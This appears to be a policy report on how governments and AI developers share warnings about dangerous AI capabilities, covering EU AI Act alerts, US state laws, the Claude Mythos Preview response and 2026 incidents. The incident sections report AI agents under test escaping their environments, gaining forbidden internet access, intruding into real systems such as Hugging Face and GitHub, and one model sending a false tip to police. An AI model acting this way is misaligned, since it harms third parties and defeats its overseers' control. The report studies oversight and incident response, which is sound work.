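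Precursor reports would also be numerous. If each of the six dangers had five precursors, 240 reports a year could become 1,200, more than the proposed office could handle. Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred to start with a "fire alarm" for large jumps and add closer monitoring later. Some experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried that such an alarm would miss a danger that grew in small steps. A reasonable compromise is for testing institutes, which can interpret precursor reports, to collect them and refer only the important changes to other agencies.

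### A shared room for secrets

Some findings are too sensitive for an ordinary reporting form. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Rebecca Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre where people from government and AI companies would combine what they know. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

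Her main example is biology. Leading models had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a 2025 test, although she points out that the test measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Suppose a company finds that its new model is close to being able to help a government develop biological weapons. The company knows what the model can do and may have noticed suspicious users, but it does not know which governments or groups are trying to make such a weapon, or what is holding them back. Intelligence agencies may know this, but they may not know that a model could now remove the obstacle.

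Cyber-offence is easier to assess because attacks are common and experts can usually see how criminals would use a new skill. Biological attacks are rare, and much of the evidence about who wants to carry one out is secret. At the fusion centre, staff with security clearances could compare the company's test results with the intelligence, run classified tests of their own, and warn both sides. Hersman would start with biology and add other subjects later.

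The centre would also deal with some legal problems. Export control law restricts who may receive information that could help someone make a weapon, so a company that sends a detailed finding to the wrong person risks a penalty and may find it safer to say nothing. Competition law can make companies nervous about sharing information with rivals. A formal body could offer legal protection and clear rules about who may receive what.

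Only US citizens could get the necessary clearances, which would exclude many employees of AI companies. Hersman proposes a "tear line", a version of a secret document that leaves out the most sensitive parts so more people can read it. She also wants firewalls to stop regulators and police from using the shared information to punish companies. That would encourage companies to be frank, but a regulator might then learn about a danger without being able to use the evidence to force the developer to act. This drawback is probably acceptable in biology, where much of the useful response, such as better screening of DNA orders and work on vaccines, does not require a case against the developer.

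### The incidents of July to October 2026

During 2026, AI models under test broke into real organisations' systems or acted against those organisations in other ways. These were accidents rather than routine test results, but each time one party had information that another urgently needed.

| Case | When it began | Who noticed, and when | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told Hugging Face |
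| Three Claude cases | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | Its testing partner and the affected organisations |
| A fourth Claude case | January | Anthropic, August | The affected parties |
| AISI's own test | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | The NCSC, GitHub and others affected |
| False tip in Philadelphia | July | Anthropic, after the event | Philadelphia police, after about two months |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's announcement (2026) did not name any public authority that the company had told,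 though it may have told some privately.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team saw an early sign in late May, about seven weeks before the alert, when it noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents were getting forbidden access to the internet. When a related security problem arose in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the messages or understand their importance. The information did not reach the people who needed it, even though these colleagues had no classification rules or confidentiality agreements between them.

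Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three cases among about 141,000 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it told its testing partner and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, and the third had still not responded by 30 July.

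The fourth case was at least six months old when Anthropic found it. The first search had missed a set of records, and Anthropic (2026) later widened the search to about 481 million records. Anthropic did not name a public authority in its July account either. Meta also said its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

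In the Anthropic cases, it took months to notice the problem but only a weekend to tell the victims. A clearing house might have helped a great deal with noticing the problem, though it would have done little to speed up telling the victims. One company's announcement led another to find, within three days, a case from April. If OpenAI had understood what its team saw in May and a clearing house had passed it on, Anthropic could have started looking in June.

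The British testers were much quicker. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a security alert on the morning of 28 July revealed that agents had been acting against real people and organisations since the 25th. Staff stopped all the test runs within an hour. AISI briefed the NCSC later that day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, and published its account a week later. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the software-sharing site that the agents had used, and the two worked together to clean up and notify the users involved. The referral to the NCSC was easier than most because AISI already knew whom to call and both bodies belong to the same government.

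AISI was also lucky. Its alert came from general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test as it ran, and in the most serious case a volunteer who maintained the targeted software had spotted and rejected the malicious code. The test went wrong four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own incident, and AISI later admitted that it had not reconsidered its agents' internet access quickly enough. A public announcement does not require anyone to check anything. A referral requiring every testing team to report within two days whether its agents could reach the internet might have prevented the AISI incident.

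The Philadelphia case was less dangerous but more awkward. In July one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam, but it could easily have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police learned where it had come from about two months later and called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. A city police force would not be on anyone's list of AI defenders, so a clearing house would also need staff who can find the right person in a local office they have never dealt with.

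The published accounts from July mention no role for TRAINS, although CISA and CAISSI both belong to it. Hersman's fusion centre probably wouldn't have helped much either, because it is meant to catch people who misuse models, and nobody was trying to misuse one in these cases. The Super Intelligence Force's warning against late reporting, or even a legal deadline, can only speed up reports of incidents that somebody has noticed.

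### How referrals fail

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle for a regulator whose staff lack security clearances. The problem is evident when the regulator receives advice without reasons, or first hears of the danger from a journalist. The easiest remedy is to write the tear-line version (the one that can be shared more widely) at the same time as the secret one, while the writers still remember which facts are sensitive.

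Confidentiality agreements cause a similar delay for commercial reasons. One sign is a long, unexplained gap between the end of a test and the first action by anyone else. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 18 days passed between the end of AISI's tests and publication. The NCSC may well have known sooner, but outsiders cannot tell. Before a test begins, the agreement with the developer should list the agencies that the testers may always inform. O'Brien and colleagues point to a type of contract that the homeland security department already uses to set out who may receive shared information and how they must protect it.

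Some finders stay silent because they fear prosecution. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets, for example, might commit a crime by receiving them. From outside, this silence looks the same as having nothing to report, so a clearing house should be suspicious if models are improving quickly in some field and it receives no reports about that field.

When nobody has a duty to answer, the sender gets only a polite acknowledgement and may send much the same warning again a few months later. The recipient should have to decide by a set reply date whether to act, pass the finding to a named body, or do nothing and give a reason. If the date passes without a reply, the finding should go automatically to a more senior official.

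Duplicate reports waste time and can hide the one that matters. CISA had a similar problem in a case that did not involve AI. According to the security training company SANS, the agency accidentally exposed some of its own passwords and keys online. It received nine automated notices about the leak before a security firm reported it through the CERT Coordination Center and personal contacts. CISA later listed ambiguous reporting channels among the lessons from the incident.

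Duplicates can also make weak evidence look strong. If two agencies forward the same test result in different words, an official might mistake their reports for the results of two independent tests. A clearing house can prevent this by giving each test a reference number and requiring everyone who passes on the result to include that number.

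## Alerts and reports backed by law

The referrals described so far depend on one body choosing to pass on a finding and another choosing to act on it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this process compulsory, and California and New York have passed narrower laws. All three laws require developers to report certain risks and incidents, and the EU can also demand access to the model.

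### Which models the EU rules cover

The strictest EU duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable or widely used enough to do harm across the Union. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

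Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the weights while keeping the same text raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is over it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not deserve the label, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as its size, training data, test results and how many people and businesses use it.

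Counting compute is useful because a developer knows the number before anyone can test the finished model. Compute poorly predicts which skills the model will have, so the law uses it only to decide who must look for them.

### What the developer must assess and report

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main kinds of large-scale harm: incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; models escaping human control; cyber-offence; harmful manipulation; and damage to fundamental rights.

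A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets the legal duties in some other way. The code requires signatories to assess the first four of those risks for every covered model, and to look for others.

The code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. The definition specifically mentions long exchanges and influence that people can't easily detect. A developer that got the 24-point result from the earlier example would have to analyse it and report it to the AI Office, but no British or American rule would require this.

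Signatories write a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers and estimates when they will build a model that reaches the next tier. This gives the AI Office a company's own forecast of its next capability jump, which would be valuable to horizon scanners. By the time a model goes on the EU market, its developer must also send the office a report with the test results and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

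The code's deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

Signatories to the code must also assign four jobs inside the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This is meant to prevent failures like the one at OpenAI, where a warning sign in May 2026 never reached the people handling the July security problem. Assigning these jobs won't make colleagues talk to each other, but it does give anyone who notices something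 odd a named person to report it to.

### The qualified alert

Developers may miss a danger or play it down in their reports. The Act therefore allows a panel of outside scientists to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on either of two grounds, set out in the European Commission's *Article 90*.

- The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level.
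- The panel has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, whether or not anyone has classified it that way.

"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard of proof, which suits early warning. The first ground is still narrow, because the risk has to be concrete and come from a particular model. A worry that models in general are getting better at hacking would not qualify. The second ground is useful when a small, efficient model is as capable as much larger ones.

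An alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the provider (the Act's word for the developer). It can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. Unlike the seven-part referral described earlier, an alert need not state a level of confidence or list people who could defend themselves, though the panel may add both.

The European Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, but it doesn't have to. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks to process a complete alert and decide whether to act. If the office needs more information from the panel, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. If the office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but not when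 it closes an alert.

If the AI Office does act, it first informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. Its options follow in Articles 91 to 94:

1. Under Article 91 the Commission can require the provider to hand over documents and information, and can fine it for false or misleading answers.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
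3. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Article 94 protects the provider's procedural rights, including its right to a hearing.

The rules for evaluations took effect in August 2026. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would let it watch what the testers do. British and American testers get only the access a developer agrees to give them.

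The same act lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has a preliminary finding that the provider broke the rules and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. The American executive order gives no agency that much power. But because the Commission's power depends on a breach, it would be harder to use against a company that had followed every rule and still built something dangerous. In that case, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

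An ordinary case moves more slowly. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can use any of these powers without an alert, whether to send questions or to start an evaluation. An alert is useful mainly because it formally warns officials, who then have two weeks to decide.

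### The panel of 60

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the members' choice for chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio is a member, as is Charlotte Stix, who co-wrote the proposal for reporting precursor capabilities. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or European Free Trade Association countries.

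Besides sending alerts, the panel advises on which models pose systemic risk, helps to develop tests and assists national authorities that ask for support. The European Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task, with the rapporteur leading the work. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the Commission, but it will not pay them for that work, because it pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

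An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. This protects companies from a campaign by a few members and makes an alert difficult to dismiss. However, it is a high bar for an early warning, because experts tend to disagree about weak signals. The panel's rules can provide for a silence procedure, in which members who raise no objection count as agreeing, and this could save time if it applied to alerts.

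The panel has no standing right to a company's internal information. Members can use published research and their own experiments, and any three of them can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outsiders. To get a provider's documents, a rapporteur needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents.

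If an alert rested on confidential documents, at least 28 of its 31 supporters would be voting on evidence they had not seen. There are good reasons to protect trade secrets, and 60 people would be a lot to share them with. But a cautious scientist might well abstain, and under a majority rule an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A summary that all 60 members could read would make the vote better informed without exposing the documents.

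Members can see much more if the Commission hires them to evaluate a model, which it can do without the usual call for applicants. They then work for the Commission and may have to step back from related panel work to avoid a conflict of interest. One member, Alessandro Abate, is already the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, so he advises the office that receives the panel's alerts. The independence rule allows this because it concerns companies.

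No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 23 November, doesn't mention one. The rules don't expressly require anyone to publish alerts, so a confidential one is possible.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on alerts from August 2025, when developers' duties began, until its own enforcement powers arrived a year later. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

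### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties. It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build products on someone else's model.

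The agents that escaped over the summer gave the office a harder case. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews).

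The panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting on 9 October. The companies had to describe every case in which a model broke out of its test environment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The panel helped the office here without issuing an alert, which made sense because everyone already knew about the incidents. An alert is more likely to be useful when the scientists know something that officials don't.

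By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter whom Bloomberg quoted. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in, then, it has so far used only the mildest of its powers in these two cases.

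The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the escapes. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead that the escapes show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Nobody will know which reading is right until the Commission makes a decision and a court reviews it.

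### California and New York

The US has no comparable federal law, but two states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The state amended it in 2026 to resemble California's more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

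| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| What developers report | Test results and risks at release; serious incidents | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Critical safety incidents |
| Who receives it | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
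| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Strongest sanction | Recall of the model; fines of up to 3% of sales | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Both states put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. California also requires them to publish a report with each new model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

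California's emergency office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. It must also accept reports from the public, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised yearly summary. But it cannot demand a model, test one or stop a release, and only the state's attorney general can sue. New York's office will be able to write detailed rules, but as in California, the attorney general brings the cases.

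California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers stolen or altered model weights, and loss of control, only if somebody dies or is injured. It covers catastrophic harm, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

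Under that definition, most 2026 incidents probably did not need reporting. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents' evasion of their restrictions met the deception test, which is open to argument. The definition does not include persuasion. A capability jump is not an incident either, though it should appear in the report on a new model.

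California's rules cover developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU's may not. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. AI companies now use unreleased models for much of their own research, so the summaries cover a period when the public has no other way to learn about a new capability. However, the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

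As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have displaced either law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, but a later federal statute could override them. SB 53 partly provides for this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

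### Do legal duties catch what voluntary testing misses?

The best evidence in favor of legal duties comes from the autumn, when the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate and could require more. A testing institute could only have asked again. Legal duties also bind companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement.

However, none of these laws is known to have revealed a dangerous capability that nobody had already noticed. Developers and testers found the jumps in capability and the accidents of 2026, and regulators followed up. Enforcement in Europe is only four months old, so this is weak evidence that the laws won't reveal one later.

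One objection is that compute thresholds become outdated. Suppose developers learn to get the same capability with a third of the compute each year. If a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, an equally capable one would take about 2.2 × 10^24 two years later, well under the EU's threshold and further under the American one. Better scaffolds and bigger token budgets can also improve a model after release without adding to its training compute. The small open model that researchers made as persuasive as GPT-4o would probably never come near either threshold.

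The EU handles part of this problem well, because the Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model, and the panel can prompt it to do so. California and New York have less flexibility. Their thresholds cover the largest companies, which for now also build the most capable closed models, but would be slow to cover a newcomer with a clever method.

Critics also object that reports arrive after the event. This is true of incident reports but less true of the EU's risk assessments, which are due by the time a model goes on the market. Even those leave little time to prepare. If the panel had voted for an alert the day after AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, the AI Office could have taken until 16 December just to decide whether to ask a question. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been out for a month. Voluntary testers had run the model before release,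 but such testing depends on the developer's goodwill, and the EU's powers may not fully apply until after release.

In practice, the most serious objection is about staff. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff, though it has no duty to enforce anything. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September New York Times report that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

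A shortage of testers makes the reports less reliable. In November, The Future Society and other campaign groups argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. I think they are right. The power to inspect a model's weights is of very little use if nobody on staff has time to look at them. The American offices have even less capacity, since emergency managers and financial supervisors are not usually experts in AI. New York, however, can charge large developers for the cost of its new office.

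The panel could make up some of the difference by using other people's tests. It can include information it gathered itself in an alert, so a published AISI result could become the basis for a legal demand in Brussels within weeks. Unpublished results would be more useful because they come earlier, but AISI could share them only if its agreements with developers allowed it, and asking developers to allow this might reduce their goodwill.

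## The response to Claude Mythos Preview, April to August 2026

In a few months, governments went from the first private warning about Claude Mythos Preview to an attempt at lasting rules. Anthropic discovered the model's hacking skill, chose whom to tell and restricted who could use it. Officials then had to test the model and warn the organisations at risk. The table counts days from the announcement on 7 April 2026.

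| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| By about 10 March | −28 | Anthropic warns US officials about the model |
| 26 March | −12 | A leak reveals the model to the public |
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces the model; US financial authorities meet bank heads |
| 10 April | 3 | Canada's finance ministry and central bank meet bank executives |
| 13 April | 6 | AISI publishes its test |
| 15 April | 8 | The British government writes to business leaders |
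| 22 April | 15 | A Bank of England group calls the financial sector "prepared" |
| 15 May | 38 | British financial authorities issue a joint statement |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 3 August | 118 | A White House official says the voluntary testing framework is final |
| 10 September | 156 | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cyber agency is testing a Mythos model |

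### Who knew before the announcement

American officials were the first to hear about the model. On 10 April Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic had warned them at least a month earlier about a model that significantly increased the risk of cyberattacks. According to an Anthropic official in Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), the company also briefed CISA and NIST's testing centre on the model's uses in attack and defence before any outside release. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, was in touch with the company a few weeks before the announcement.

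The public learned of the model by accident, because Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported this on 26 March. The draft called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Three days later, *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) described the private warnings to officials. A horizon-scanning team that read the business press therefore had 12 days' notice before 7 April, although it could not check whether the draft was accurate. The first known meetings between financial authorities and banks about the model still took place on or after that date.

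Federal agencies found it much easier to learn about the model than to get access to it. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the White House had told federal agencies to phase those tools out. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic said it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos Preview, but it was unclear whether the government was accepting. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Treasury and the national cyber director were still negotiating access two weeks after the announcement. CISA had heard about the model before most banks did, but waited roughly two months to use it.

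### How Project Glasswing limited access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave defenders access to the model instead of releasing it to the public. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were to search for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

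The plan relied on software updates to spread the benefit. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, every hospital and council that installs the update is safer, whether or not its staff have heard of Mythos. Early access for a few dozen software makers can therefore protect far more people than early access for the same number of hospitals. It does little for organisations whose equipment is too old to receive updates, or that take months to install them.

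By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and fixing the flaws now took longer than finding them. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project.

Accounts differ on who limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic presented the limits as its own decision, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the company had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The law firm CMS wrote in *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) that access had stayed at around 40 organisations because the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely. These accounts may describe different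 moments, since Anthropic could have restricted the model by choice and then met official resistance when it wanted to add partners.

There was no public rule on who qualified for access. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the most striking thing was how much everyone relied on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Some open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it. A release would have helped small projects, but attackers would have received the model on the same day.

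In April, a group of users reportedly got around the restrictions on the model by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Holding back a model gives defenders extra time only until a competitor releases a similar one, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.4-Cyber within about ten days of the Mythos announcement. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, described OpenAI's model as similarly capable and subject to far looser limits.

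### The first 15 days

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. They wanted to be sure that the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. The timing suggests that Anthropic's briefings had reached the Treasury beforehand.

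The meeting seems to have prompted Wall Street banks to act. Within days, they had begun testing the model internally after officials urged them to use it to find weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026). In Canada, the finance ministry, the central bank and bank executives discussed the model on 10 April, a ministry spokesperson said in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

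Britain published evidence first. Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed on 10 April that AISI had tested the model and that the government had acted on the findings. On 13 April AISI published its results and warned that they did not show whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended system. It recommended that organisations use security updates, access controls and the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. The government followed with an open letter to business leaders on 15 April.

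By 12 April the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the UK Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about weaknesses in critical IT systems, according to Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic's latest AI model* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, named Mythos in a speech in New York on 15 April.

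Those talks fed into the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a standing body that the Bank convenes. According to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*, its members include the chief executives of Britain's eight largest banks, four financial infrastructure providers and two insurers, as well as the Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC. Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group said after meeting on 22 April that the industry was "prepared" for the new models.

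That statement should be read with some caution, because the banks and their supervisors were judging their own preparations. About a week earlier, Anthropic was still planning to offer the model to British financial institutions, so most of them had probably had little time to run it on their own systems. "Prepared" could reasonably mean that they had people and emergency plans in place, but they could hardly have known how many flaws the model would find in their systems.

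### From warnings to policy

In May the response became more international. At Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulation among major economies, on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences. According to CMS, the International Monetary Fund warned that such models made cyber risk a possible "macro-financial shock".

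On 15 May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement. It told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix flaws faster, check suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover quickly from an attack. It also warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become "progressively more exposed". A note at the end of the text on the FCA website said the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations.

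After 38 days, British firms had a clearer summary of their existing duties. This was less of a failure than it sounds, because the rules on operational resilience already required banks to withstand serious disruption, so supervisors could have asked a bank about Mythos on the first day. New rules would have taken much longer to write and might have been a generation of models out of date when they were finished.

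In the United States, where the government had fewer rules to rely on, the June executive order asked agencies to create a testing scheme and a clearing house. Some of its tasks resemble those in an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The June order provided no new money, and the Treasury, which was supposed to lead the clearing house, had made no specific budget request for it.

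Dating the framework to 3 August also favours the administration, because companies went to Washington the next day to review the "current draft" (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### What European bodies could see

Most European agencies learned about Mythos Preview from the news. Haeck and Clark (2026) spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies in April for *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model*. Only Germany's BSI said it had discussed the model with Anthropic. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said conversations with the developers had given the agency "meaningful insight", but it had not run the model. The Dutch agency said it was hard to verify the impact of the reported flaws without technical details.

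The European Commission received information about Mythos before it had access to the model. By 4 May, Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the model's cyber capabilities, according to Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis in Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). Two days later, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told the European Parliament that talks had not produced access, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI then offered the Commission its own cyber model, so a company's commercial interest in looking helpful provided some of the access that a legal power might have secured.

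Part of the difficulty was that the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. Experts also disagreed about whether the AI Act covered Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, who advised on the drafting of the Act, said Europe had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* similarly argued that a closed preview might keep the model outside the law. Farrell thought the Act applied from the earliest stage of training if a developer planned to sell the model in the EU. The Commission relied on the code of practice that Anthropic had signed. Its spokesman said the code covered risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026).

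At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for the model. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements.

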